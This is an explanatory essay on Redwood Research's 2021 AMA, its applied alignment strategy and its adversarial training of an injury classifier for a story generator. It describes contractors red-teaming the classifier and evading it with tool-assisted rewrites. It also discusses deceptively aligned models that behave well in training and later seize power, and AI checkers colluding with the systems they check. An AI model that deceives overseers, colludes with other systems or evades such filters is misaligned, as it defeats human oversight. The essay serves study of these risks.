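# Redwood Research's 2021 "Ask Me Anything" on applied alignment research

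## The thread, the organisation and the ideas it took for granted

In October 2021 Redwood Research, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In an AMA, a common kind of online thread, the hosts introduce themselves, readers post questions, and the hosts answer over a few days. Redwood had been working for only a few months on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

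Redwood's chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, opened the thread on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 October, posting under his first name. Buck (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, promised answers mostly on the 6th and 7th, and replies continued into the 8th. The thread drew 49 comments, and the opening post reached a score of about 107, which is a sum of weighted votes. Redwood also posted the invitation on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on the more technical Alignment Forum, but almost nobody responded there, so nearly all the discussion is on the Effective Altruism Forum.

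### Redwood in the autumn of 2021

Ten people worked at Redwood. Nate Thomas was chief executive, Shlegeris ran the technical side, and Bill Zito was chief operating officer and also wrote software. Thomas came from physics. According to his staff profile, Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, he has published on condensed matter and quantum gravity as well as on machine learning and AI safety. Shlegeris had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment nonprofit, before he turned to experimental work in mid-2021, according to his profile, Redwood Research's *buck shlegeris*.

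Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt (who joined Redwood at the end of 2021) discussed this period some years later in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Redwood grew out of a different project, which Shlegeris and some colleagues dropped to do AI safety experiments. All of Redwood's technical staff, perhaps six people, worked on the first experiment. That fits *Redwood Research's current project*, written two weeks before the AMA, in which Shlegeris (2021) thanked a full-time technical team of six, including himself and Thomas.

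Redwood's team was not made up of famous machine-learning researchers, and one reader, Jack R, asked about this. Shlegeris named Daniel Ziegler and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen as the people with the most relevant experience. Ziegler had worked at OpenAI on the language model GPT-3 and on several alignment projects. Redwood went most often for outside advice to Paul Christiano and to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

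Christiano also sat on the three-person board, with Thomas and Holden Karnofsky. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a page of figures from the charity's tax returns, lists Karnofsky as treasurer and Christiano as secretary in 2021, both without pay. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, then started the Alignment Research Center, a group that worked on theory. He also suggested the kind of project Redwood was running. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which supplied much of Redwood's money, and critics later raised his dual role.

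Published totals for Redwood's first round of funding differ. Open Philanthropy reports $9,420,000 across four grants for general support, which Redwood could spend as it saw fit. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, has a nearly identical notice that lists two grants totalling $8,790,000. This is probably an earlier version of the same announcement, so the two totals should not be added together. The first round dates from 2021, since Open Philanthropy referred to "our 2021 support" when it recommended a further $10.7 million.

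Redwood's tax return for 2021 lists $13.9 million in contributions. At least about $4.5 million of that must have come from other donors or from Open Philanthropy money outside the four grants. Redwood spent $2.34 million that year and ended it with net assets of $11.6 million. Those assets were less than the next year's spending, which rose to $12.8 million according to ProPublica. Still, money was not the constraint in October 2021. When a reader asked about bottlenecks over the next five years, Shlegeris talked about hiring, a shortage of good projects and the difficulty of staying coordinated, and did not mention funding.

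### What the participants already believed

Redwood introduced itself as a "longtermist" organisation, and nobody in the thread asked what that meant. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. An existential risk, or "x-risk" in the thread's shorthand, is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined in some other way. On the longtermist view, even a small reduction in such a risk is worth a great deal, because the future could hold vast numbers of people.

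One can hold the second without the first, though. Open Philanthropy's grant notice gives the purpose of Redwood's work as reducing global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures' notice gives it as improving the long-run future. Someone who cares only about people alive today could share Open Philanthropy's stated purpose.

The worry behind alignment research is that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves that pursue something other than what their builders wanted. Two months after the AMA, Christiano gave a narrower definition of alignment in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). He called it "intent alignment", meaning that a system is *trying* to do what you want it to do. An AI that tries to help and blunders is still aligned on this definition. Making a system more skilful does not by itself make it aligned, because a highly competent system may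 have other aims, however well it behaves for now.

Redwood described its approach as mostly "prosaic". Prosaic alignment assumes that powerful AI will come from methods much like today's machine learning, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. All of Redwood's plans relied on this assumption. Practice on a 2021 language model (a program that continues text by predicting what comes next) may carry over to dangerous future systems if they are built in a broadly similar way, but it would be much less useful if powerful AI works on quite different principles.

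Redwood chose the practical side of prosaic alignment, which it called "applied alignment research". This meant taking a proposed idea for aligning AI and finding out how to make it work. The opening post gave two examples of such ideas, amplification and transparency. Amplification means giving a human supervisor AI assistance, so that the supervisor can judge work that would otherwise be too hard to check. Transparency, which researchers now usually call interpretability, means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It later became a main line of Redwood's research, but after the opening post it comes up only twice in the AMA, in a reader's question about academia and in Shlegeris's reply.

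Applied work addresses what Shlegeris called the "theory-practice gap", the difference between what an alignment method could achieve in principle and what it achieves when people use it.

Some of the thread's technical vocabulary came from Redwood's project at the time, an attempt to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury. The project centred on a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter does. Redwood's classifier read a passage of fiction with a proposed continuation and estimated the probability that a human reader would say somebody got hurt. A classifier like this gives only a probability, so its users must also choose a threshold, the probability above which they reject the text.

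Machine-learning researchers usually measure such a model by its average performance, the share of randomly drawn test cases it gets right. Redwood cared about the worst case, which is a much harsher standard. A model that fails once in every 10,000 outputs is 99.99 per cent reliable on average, which is superb for most purposes. But if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *N* outputs is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*, or about 63 per cent for 10,000 outputs. If a single failure could be a catastrophe, the average hardly matters. The independence assumption is also optimistic, since a hostile user or an unfamiliar situation can supply bad inputs far more often than chance would.

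Shlegeris explained the aim by comparing it to that of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an OpenAI project led by Christiano. In that project, people compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a model to write the kind people preferred. He suggested that Redwood's project was something like that, but for worst-case performance.

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures, because the model passes nearly every test. In adversarial training, people or other programs search for inputs on which the model goes wrong. The researchers add those inputs, with the correct answers, to the training data, train the model again, and repeat the search on the improved version. These inputs are called adversarial examples. In image recognition research, the term often means a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice. Redwood used it more loosely, for any text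 that fooled the model, including text written from scratch for the purpose, which gives the attacker many more options.

### Who asked, and who answered

Twenty of the 49 comments opened a new line of questioning, and Redwood replied to 19 of them. Buck Shlegeris wrote 17 of those replies and dealt with two follow-up questions as well. Thomas wrote one long answer, and Zito wrote a short one, to a user who wanted to know what kind of legal entity Redwood was and whether shareholders might one day profit. (It was a nonprofit with no plans to make profits, Zito replied, though it might earn something by advising AI companies on alignment.)

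The thread is very largely Shlegeris's own account, although it reads like the organisation's. He was open about this, telling one questioner that his coworkers might think of examples he had missed, and warning in his September description of the project that they probably disagreed with him on various points. Most of the views are best attributed to him, and only the opening statement of aims to Redwood as a whole.

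The highest-scoring question, at 28, came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who asked what would have to happen before alignment research motivated by existential risk could employ a thousand researchers and engineers. This was the one question Thomas answered. He estimated that the field had very roughly a hundred people, and his answer scored 26. A joke question from Peter Wildeford scored 27. He asked how anyone could know that the answers came from Redwood's staff and not from "cleverly trained text models". Shlegeris replied with an answer that GPT-3 had written, which proposed a disclaimer, and the reply scored 28.

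The mood was warm (one reader began, "This looks brilliant"), and the questions were often good. Thomas Kwa asked Shlegeris to imagine that it was 2027 and Redwood had used hundreds of person-years without being useful, and to explain what had happened. Jack R asked a similar question set in 2035, in which Redwood's tools worked but the richest AI companies did not bother to use them. ThomasWoodside asked how an organisation that was not building advanced AI would influence those that were. Jack R then asked how much governance mattered compared with other kinds of coordination, and Shlegeris replied that it was a great question and that he had no good answer.

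Nobody in the thread disputed that advanced AI might be an existential danger, or that a ten-person nonprofit was a sensible response to it. That is unsurprising on this forum, where readers shared Redwood's premises and asked about its plan, and it limits what we can learn from the reception. Several readers were also thinking about their own careers. Ansh R asked how a software engineer with no machine-learning background could become employable at Redwood, and how it structured its pay.

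The opening post also advertised jobs in research, engineering and office management. In the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed how Redwood had presented its first paper. Shlegeris recalled competing for hires with Anthropic, then a new AI company, and feeling pressure "to project strength" in a way he came to regret. That is a reason to read the AMA partly as a pitch, though an unusually self-doubting one. In his answer to Kwa, Shlegeris said there was a big risk that Redwood was confused about the alignment problem itself.

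Praise also came from outside the forum. In the newsletter that MIRI (2021) sent out on 7 October, while the thread was still live, its senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the injury project "genuinely interesting" because for once he could not predict the results from the description. He expected success on the basic problem, but wanted to learn whether people would always be able to fool the classifier, even after it was retrained on their first tricks, and how much harmless text it would have to reject to catch everything violent. These questions about the experiment were sharper than most in the AMA. MIRI had ties to Redwood, since Shlegeris used to work there, and the same newsletter pointed readers to Redwood's vacancies and to paid work at $30 an hour trying to trick the model.

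A few questions went unanswered. Shlegeris had predicted that materials for bringing newcomers into alignment research would keep improving, and the user casebash asked what the main improvement had been so far. No one replied, though Shlegeris was still answering other people about twenty hours later. Linch, who planned to work on AI governance, asked whether Redwood had questions in that area that it wanted answered, and also got no reply.

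The more serious gap is the last question, which went unanswered. The user prattle asked how likely it was that standard machine-learning research would solve Redwood's problems anyway while pursuing better performance, and whether this affected Redwood's choice of projects. If it was likely, Redwood was using scarce staff on work that industry would have done without them. The question arrived at 00:23 on 9 October, 44 minutes after Shlegeris's final comment, so there is no need to suspect evasion.

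He had touched on the subject a day or two earlier. He told casebash that he expected most future research in the style of the summarising project to come from people who needed it for practical reasons. He told another reader that people with no interest in existential risk would do much more of the work if most of the alignment problem shows up on a smaller scale in weaker systems. Neither remark covers worst-case reliability, which Redwood had chosen to work on, and he gave no estimate for it.

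## How Redwood argued for its strategy

Redwood wanted to do valuable alignment work that nobody else would have done. It planned to take promising alignment methods proposed by theorists, mostly at other organisations, and get them to work on current models. AI companies could then adopt the methods more easily, because Redwood would already have dealt with the practical problems.

### The theory-practice gap

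Shlegeris, in *The theory-practice gap*, an essay from September 2021, compared AI systems by how capable they are. At the top is what he called the "unaligned benchmark", the system a developer gets by training for general capability and nothing else. The developer has no idea how this system thinks, and can point it at some goals but not others. Below it comes the best system that known alignment methods could produce in principle, and lower still comes the system that people using those methods will produce in practice. If we call these levels of capability *B*, *T* and *A*, the total shortfall is

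*B* − *A* = (*B* − *T*) + (*T* − *A*).

Theorists can shrink *B* − *T* by inventing better methods. Applied researchers can shrink *T* − *A*, the theory-practice gap, by getting more out of existing methods. Both gaps matter because someone may well build the benchmark if the aligned alternative is much weaker.

*T* is probably lower than *B* because most proposals, as Shlegeris saw them, keep an AI within what humans can understand, perhaps with help from AI. Some useful concepts may be beyond any human, and a system that can never use them will probably be weaker. One hope is that good behaviour learned on cases people can check will carry over to cases they can't, which would raise *T*. Whether it does depends on how neural networks behave in practice, and nobody can derive that from theory.

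*A* can fall below *T* for several kinds of reasons. Collecting human feedback is tedious and takes a lot of quality control. Interpretability tools fell far short even of their own theoretical limits. Some questions, such as whether any input at all would make a system misbehave, may take more computation than anyone will ever have. Shlegeris deliberately grouped the practical and fundamental obstacles together to stress that the theoretical problem might remain even if all of them went away. This makes the term broader than it sounds, since it covers both labelling, which an organisation like Redwood could do a good deal about, and computational hardness, which it could do very little about.

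The case for applied work depends heavily on the size of *B* − *T*. If good behaviour carries over easily, *T* is close to *B* and practical work is nearly all that remains. If *T* is far below *B*, as Shlegeris thought a typical MIRI researcher would say, even fully closing the practical gap leaves a system that is too weak or not really aligned. His own view was somewhere in between, and he was not very comfortable with it. He gave about a 30 per cent chance that, before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), someone would find a scheme that clearly solved most of the problems with existing ones.

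The full version of the plan needed a theoretical advance that Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, thought less likely than not. He acknowledged this dependence in the AMA, writing that he would be fairly surprised if anyone found methods he was confident in without more theoretical progress. Redwood had no active plans to do much theory itself, he wrote, but would collaborate with theorists elsewhere.

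### Practising for the real thing

A reader, SamClarke, asked for an example of the strange, theory-driven projects that Redwood hoped to take on. Shlegeris suggested imitative generalisation, a proposal for getting trustworthy answers from a model when its trainers can't check them. Researchers search for a set of instructions that people find plausible and that lets them correctly answer the questions that can be checked. They then train a model to predict how people with those instructions would answer the rest.

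This would need practical work because the instructions might be far too long for anyone to read, and much of what a model has learned about images, for example, may be impossible to put into words. Shlegeris could imagine that it would be hard to get industry labs to put in the effort, so he thought Redwood could make a difference by doing the work for them.

He also said that if theorists announced next week that they had solved alignment, applied researchers should try the new methods on the most capable systems available, fix any problems, and repeat the exercise every year. He called these exercises "fire drills for AI safety" and said that when a company came to build AGI, it could hire the people who had been practising.

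Redwood's strategy involves a trade-off. Researchers learn most from practicing on today's models if the problems of future systems already appear in them on a small scale. But in that case, as Shlegeris pointed out, people with no interest in existential risk will do much more of the work anyway. If the problems appear only in much stronger systems, Redwood's effort is harder to replace, but practice on weak models is a poorer guide. The plan works best when current models have the problem and their makers have little commercial reason to fix it.

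### Pressure and inconvenience

Redwood was not trying to build AGI, so its work could matter only if the companies building AGI used the results. Buck Shlegeris offered a simple model in which a company uses a sufficiently reliable alignment method if the pressure on it to do so is greater than the inconvenience.

Pressure can come from a company's leadership, its employees, its investors, regulators and customers. These are the same groups, he noted, that get companies to spend money on animal welfare or on reducing environmental damage. His examples of inconvenience assumed a method that was competitive in principle:

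- The method may need different technology. His deliberately silly example was an alignment method that required writing the training code in Haskell, a less error-prone language than Python. Haskell isn't fundamentally worse for machine learning, but all the existing tools are in Python.
- It may need a more complicated process with more moving parts.
- It may need skills the company lacks. Shlegeris had the impression that machine-learning researchers dislike dealing with human labellers and so make too little use of methods that involve them.
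- It may need capable, independent "red teams", groups that try to make the system fail, and a company that takes their concerns seriously.

He then imagined three reasons companies might end up ignoring good methods. They might not care, though this would have surprised him, since he thought anyone determined enough could persuade all the existing labs to do fairly easy things. They might care somewhat but find the methods too inconvenient, and much of the point of applied research was to prevent this. Or the methods might not be competitive, in which case even a lot of pressure might not be enough.

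A made-up example shows how Redwood's work could lead a company to adopt a safer system. Suppose the company is under enough pressure to accept $5 million in cost and delay for such a system. The method costs $8 million, so the company declines: $3 million for computing, $2 million for human labellers and $3 million for finding out how to make it work. Applied researchers then publish a tested version, which cuts the cost of making the method work to $500,000. This brings the total to $5.5 million, which is still too much. If the researchers can also supply someone who has run such a labelling operation before, and this halves the cost of labelling, the total falls to $4.5 million and the company goes ahead.

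The same saving would change nothing at a company willing to spend only $1 million, or at one that would have paid $10 million anyway. Applied research changes a company's decision only if the pressure on it is enough to make it pay the new cost but not the old one. This fits Shlegeris's description of the audience as labs that were "already fairly motivated" to use alignment methods. Redwood had no plans to add to the pressure, though he wouldn't have been shocked if it eventually did. I suspect he understated the effect of cheap methods on that pressure, since a regulator can more easily demand something that competitors already do at little cost.

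The model assumes that a company knows which methods are reliable and whether it needs one. Knowing this may be the hardest part. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says developers might wrongly believe a system is safe because a sophisticated AI could behave well in tests while hiding its aims. Such a company may be under enormous pressure to be careful and still see no reason to do more.

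How inconvenient a method is also depends on a company's rivals. A month's delay matters much less to a company that is a year ahead than to one that is a week behind. 80,000 Hours also points out that a company may race because it thinks its rival's plans are more dangerous than its own, in which case its concern for safety makes it hurry.

The model also covers only one company at a time, while the danger may depend on all of them. If ten companies can each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of adopting the necessary method, the chance that all ten adopt it is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Making adoption likely at each company is therefore not nearly enough if one careless company can cause a catastrophe.

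Events in September 2026 support part of Shlegeris's list but also show that it is incomplete. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction and announced it in a viral post. Public attention to AI risk then surged. The list includes employees but not the general public. (Elsewhere in the AMA, Shlegeris was less hopeful about public pressure than about regulation and voluntary coordination between labs.) The heads of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown. In the model, a company can only use a method or not use it, and can't choose to wait until a better one exists.

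### The size of the risk

Shlegeris thought that about 30 per cent of the risk of an AI accident, meaning an unintended catastrophe, might come from people not using known solutions. On his numbers, most of the danger came from not having a solution in time. He put the overall existential risk from AI this century at about 25 per cent. Even if all of that were accident risk, unused solutions would account for about 7.5 percentage points.

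He also guessed how the 25 per cent total would change with the amount of alignment research, adjusted for quality, done by people worried about existential risk. Twice as much research would lower it to 15 per cent, and half as much would raise it to 35. He had no explicit model, said he "just made these second two numbers up right now", and expected that two hours of thought might change them noticeably. He still concluded from them that this research was really important.

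The numbers support little more than that. If each doubling cut the risk by ten percentage points, a tenfold increase would cut it by 33, to below zero, so the benefit of each doubling must shrink at some point. The starting figure is also higher than many other estimates. 80,000 Hours cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent on average, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38 per cent. Existential risk is a wider category than extinction, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

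### From a hundred researchers to a thousand

Zach Stein-Perlman had asked about a tenfold increase, and Nate Thomas named three bottlenecks in reply. The field needed more tractable projects that people expected to help, institutions where people could easily coordinate, and people willing to work on the problem once such institutions existed. Redwood was working mainly on institutions. It would collect project ideas from researchers across the field, hire people to carry them out, and give them managers and operational support.

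Starting from his estimate of about 100 people in the field, which he had rounded to the nearest power of ten, Thomas offered, as wild speculation, a good and achievable way to distribute a thousand:

| Kind of institution | Thomas's guess for 2021 | His possible split of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment-focused organisations | 30 | 500 |
| Industry labs | 30 | 300 |
| Academia | 30 | 100 |
| Independent researchers | 10 | 50 |
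| Government agencies | 0 | 50 |

The largest share goes to organisations like his own. He argued that good alignment research takes focus, which is hard to keep in a place with other priorities. He also gave the opposing case, that researchers may need close contact with the best people in machine learning, or technology that only a large lab can develop. He expected industry labs to be a safer bet with less chance of outstanding results.

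Thomas guessed that another 30 to 100 people would start work on alignment if the right institutions existed. By his figures, better institutions could at most roughly double the field, and the rest of the thousand would have to be recruited. He looked to Open Philanthropy and university groups to do the recruiting.

He did not think the field had to wait for more capable models. He guessed that less than half of the alignment work possible with current models had been done, and he could imagine ten or more further projects as helpful as *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. This was compatible with his worry about a shortage of projects, because Redwood's first experiment occupied about six people, and ten projects of that size would employ only sixty.

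The field has grown a lot since. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people, which it considers a likely undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly present their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. Neither figure is directly comparable with Thomas's. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical work, and the rest worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. The field therefore had fewer than a thousand researchers and engineers in 2025 by that count, but it may have reached a thousand if the people missed are included.

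The government sector grew faster than Thomas imagined. In 2021 he knew of no government agency that employed alignment researchers, and he tentatively allotted the whole sector 50 people, tied for the smallest share. Britain's AI Security Institute alone now has more than 100 technical staff, according to the institute, though they don't all belong in Thomas's category because much of their work is testing AI systems.

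### Collusion, experience and ways to fail

A reader called prattle asked whether Redwood's project suited only some kinds of future AI. Buck Shlegeris replied that the methods the project was preparing for would work best if developers could build systems that did well on average in training and were competitive with unaligned ones in capability and training cost.

His main worry was collusion. People will probably need AI systems to help check other AI systems, since humans alone won't find every flaw in a superhuman model. If the checker cooperates with the system it is checking, bad behaviour can go unnoticed even during training. He thought collusion was especially likely if developers could afford to train a powerful AI from scratch only a few times, because the checker and the system would then be very similar. Separately trained systems might collude too. They may need to communicate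 to be useful, or they may coordinate without contact by each working out what the other would do (philosophers call this "acausal trade").

Redwood's research was therefore most useful if one could assume that AI systems would not collude. Shlegeris said that some people thought the methods might work without that assumption, and that he had no strong opinion. This is a large concession, because the systems that people most need AI to check are also the most capable of colluding with their checkers.

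Jack R raised doubts about the team's record in machine learning. Shlegeris answered that Redwood's projects needed much the same expertise as *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, and that the team had comparable expertise as well as Christiano's advice. The skills he had in mind were getting a model to do better at a classification task, reasoning about how the task resembles the alignment problem, and deciding how to give feedback to labellers. He accepted that some kinds of research would be hard for Redwood. He wasn't worried that outsiders would ignore its results, because in his experience machine-learning researchers judged work on its merits.

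The comparison is reasonable for the injury project, which used methods similar to those of the summarising work. It is less reassuring about imitative generalisation, which nobody had yet got to work. Critics later questioned the team's experience.

Shlegeris was more pessimistic when Thomas Kwa asked him to imagine that Redwood had failed by 2027 and explain why. He said Redwood might have done its research badly because of poor organisation, poor infrastructure or an inability to hire some crucial kind of person. It might also have done the research well but found that the projects didn't work. He was unsure whether to count this as failure, since a negative result can be informative, but he would if Redwood could have known beforehand why the projects wouldn't work. Finally, the projects might have succeeded but been useless because Redwood had misunderstood the alignment problem.

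He thought that if Redwood failed, it would most likely do so before spending a hundred researcher-years, so his list included ways it could waste thirty. The list leaves out the possibility that companies decline to adopt useful methods, which Jack R asked about separately and the pressure model describes. Redwood also hoped to build up people and skills for later research, including at other organisations that might poach its staff. Kwa's scenario would require that effort to fail too.

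## The experiment: a story generator that must never describe an injury

In the AMA, a reader asked how the injury project's process might generalise if it succeeded. Buck Shlegeris replied that he didn't think it would generalise, in the sense that Redwood would never apply it directly to the problems it really cared about. Redwood's adversarial training relied on human ingenuity, which won't be enough against a superhuman system.

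He still thought the project was a useful step, partly because research needs baselines. Machine-learning papers often claim that a new technique beats an old one when the old one works just as well if you use it properly. Redwood wanted to know how well plain adversarial training could work before trying anything cleverer.

The cleverer methods also share subproblems with the plain one. In some of them, people use powerful AI tools to find failures, and Shlegeris saw a continuum between those tools and the simple ones Redwood was building. Another such method is relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker doesn't have to produce an input that makes the model fail. Redwood's (admittedly contrived) example was a model that misbehaves only when it sees a Bitcoin transaction record long enough to show that the year is 2030. An attacker could know this and still be unable to fabricate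 the record.

Paul Christiano made a more direct case for the project, though he warned that he might be biased because he had proposed it and sat on Redwood's board. He divided the alignment problem into two parts: people may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad, and a system that behaves well throughout training may still do something catastrophic in rare cases later. He spent nearly all his own time on the first problem, while Redwood's project addressed the second.

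Christiano worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but intends to behave differently once it could really seize power. He proposed creating many fake opportunities for the model to do so. If it does something terrible in one of them, no one is harmed, and its developers at least learn that they have a problem. He hoped that AI companies would eventually have whole departments doing this, and he thought teams of 20 or more at the leading labs were realistic within ten years.

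He admitted that the approach fails if the model is much smarter than its testers and their AI helpers, because it can then cause trouble too subtly for them to notice. The analogy was also imperfect because Redwood's system made "honest mistakes" rather than waiting for a chance to cause trouble. Christiano guessed that such differences reduced the project's usefulness by a factor of about two rather than a hundred.

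### Generate, score, try again

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished system, which takes three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. The generator was GPT-Neo, a freely available language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which Redwood trained further on fan fiction. Redwood took the stories in alphabetical order of file name and stopped early, so most were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. If a character in the prompt asked for someone's name, the generator gave the name "Alex" about 70 per cent of the time.

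The classifier was much smaller, with 304 million parameters. Redwood trained it on 166,210 passages that people had labelled. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and the new sentence either introduced it or made it worse than the prompt had suggested. Illness and death counted too. Damage to robots and skeletons did not, so the labellers had to ask whether harm to vampires or the Terminator counted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the rules for such cases were eight pages long.

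The system draws a sentence from the generator, and the classifier scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the system discards the sentence and draws another, giving up after 100 attempts.

A filter that rejects everything is safe but useless, so Redwood needed to measure how much filtering reduced quality. It asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a 50 per cent win rate means no loss of quality. It then chose the strictest threshold at which it could be confident that filtered sentences would win at least 48 per cent of the time. The system therefore discarded any sentence with more than about a 0.2 per cent estimated chance of describing an injury. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences at this setting, yet the filtered stories still won 49.4 per cent of comparisons.

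The filter reduced quality very little because a story can go almost anywhere next, so another decent sentence is usually available. In one example from Astral Codex Ten, the only sentence to pass the filter was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, agreed in his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that such a strict filter would probably do more damage on a task with fewer good answers. Redwood also measured quality on ordinary prompts, and Shlegeris had estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of those were at all likely to lead to an injury.

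Redwood had planned next to train a single generator that wouldn't need the filter, using the classifier's scores as the reward. It dropped the plan after deciding that the main gain would be speed. If the filter accepts 99.9 per cent of the sentences from an ordinarily trained generator, the system redraws only about one sentence in a thousand, which adds roughly 0.1 per cent to the computation needed for generation. Redwood thought it could also make the classifier need very little extra computation by building it into the generator, though it never tried. It later said that the question was subtler than it had thought.

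### Looking for rare mistakes

Labelling is expensive, so it matters which sentences people label. In his September 2021 description of the project, Shlegeris recommended labelling those that the classifier had only just accepted. Suppose the classifier accepts any sentence it estimates is at least 99 per cent likely to be safe. If its estimates are accurate, people who label a thousand sentences rated 99.1 per cent safe should find about nine mistakes, while those who label a thousand rated 99.9 per cent safe should find about one.

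A commenter objected that a classifier learns most from cases it rates near 50 per cent. Another replied that the filter rejects those cases anyway, so correcting their scores prevents no injuries. I mostly agree with Shlegeris about finding errors, but learning from them is a separate problem, and the first commenter was right that hard cases far from the threshold may teach the classifier something general. The ninefold figure also depends on accurate estimates, and Shlegeris described the classifier's scores at the time as extremely uncalibrated.

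Redwood also faced a deeper difficulty, which Shlegeris called "kind of a no-free-lunch theorem". Any automatic method for spotting the classifier's likely mistakes could become part of the classifier. If a second model detects injuries that the first one misses, you can run both. Redwood still needed people to find the mistakes that both models miss.

Ziegler and colleagues ran three rounds of attacks and retrained the classifier after each. First, contractors wrote stories from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score, trying to describe an injury while getting the score below 5 per cent. This added 1,492 passages to the training data. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful attacks, and people checked the results, since recognising an injury is much quicker than inventing a deceptive one. This added another 12,514 passages.

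For the last round, Redwood had contractors rewrite passages that described an injury, using a page that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most, and the contractor had to choose ones that kept the injury. The contractors produced 4,904 passages this way. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed an ordinary passage from the training data for every adversarial one they added.

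### Four and a half nines

About 2.4 per cent of the unfiltered generator's sentences described an injury. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the strict threshold, without adversarial training, reduced this about 800-fold, to 0.003 per cent. After all three rounds of adversarial training, the estimate was 0.002 per cent.

The difference between 0.003 and 0.002 per cent is not meaningful. Each classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 sentences. The estimates differ because the researchers weighted each prompt by how many sentences the system would have to draw before accepting one. A prompt where the filter rejects 19 sentences in 20 counts 20 times as much as one where it rejects none, because the classifier has 20 times as many chances to miss an injury. The 95 per cent interval for the final classifier ran from zero to 0.0056 per cent, and the researchers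 thought even this was probably too narrow. The final classifier's two misses were also debatable. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which might mean that he had been drunk.

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 99.9 per cent is three nines. For a failure rate *p* the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*, which gives

−log₁₀(0.00002) ≈ 4.7

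for the final classifier, and about 4.5 for the one without adversarial training. Christiano had hoped for something more like 10 to 30. Ten nines would mean one failure in ten billion, which is 200,000 times better than Redwood's result. At 0.002 per cent, a system that wrote 100 million sentences would still describe about 2,000 injuries.

Nobody could confirm ten nines by random testing anyway. You would need about 30 billion sentences without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident, and Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 at about $10,000, so the bill would be around $10 billion. This is why the researchers also measured how long it took people to break the classifier on purpose:

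| Average minutes to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contractors without the tools | 20 | 44 |
| Contractors with the tools | 13 | 26 |

Ziegler told Filan that the two measures loosely correspond to two strategies a deceptive model could use. It might fail at random, so rarely that nobody sees it happen in training, or it might wait for a striking change that shows it is no longer in training. Random sampling addresses the first strategy, and deliberate attacks address the second.

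Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, with or without the tools. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions, and most attacks that beat it also worked on those versions, so the training seems to have fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. But a contractor with the tools could break the final classifier in 26 minutes, only slightly longer than a contractor without them had needed to break the original.

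### "Did this whole thing actually work?"

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked this when Redwood announced the results. He had hoped robustness would improve by many orders of magnitude, until an unassisted person couldn't find a failure at all. Instead, finding one took twice as much work. He wrote that a few more doublings might matter, but that the first was probably the easiest to achieve.

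Ziegler agreed that he had hoped for more. He thought Redwood had made more progress on attack than on defence, and guessed that the word-replacement tool made attacks about ten times faster. The later comparison in the table shows a speedup of 1.5 to 1.7 times. He pointed out that about 4,900 examples is very little for a model of that size to learn from, and that bigger models should need fewer. In August he told Filan the results were "a little bit disappointing".

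In September 2022 he went further and wrote that the announcement's tone had been too positive, and that Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. A Redwood researcher had since used the tools to write, in about 40 minutes, a passage in which a man's eyes explode "and he died instantly", followed by irrelevant text about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10 per cent chance of describing an injury, well below the threshold.

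Worse, the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, it rated more than 99 per cent of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, even though people had labelled most such rewrites injurious. It caught nearly all of them at the threshold actually used, 0.2 per cent. Training had apparently raised their scores just enough to trip the filter, without teaching the classifier to recognise injuries reliably.

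Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing the contractors' style. If so, it had become more likely to flag text that looked like an attack but had not improved much otherwise. This is very close to the failure the project was supposed to help prevent, and Ziegler expected the problem to persist as AI became much more powerful.

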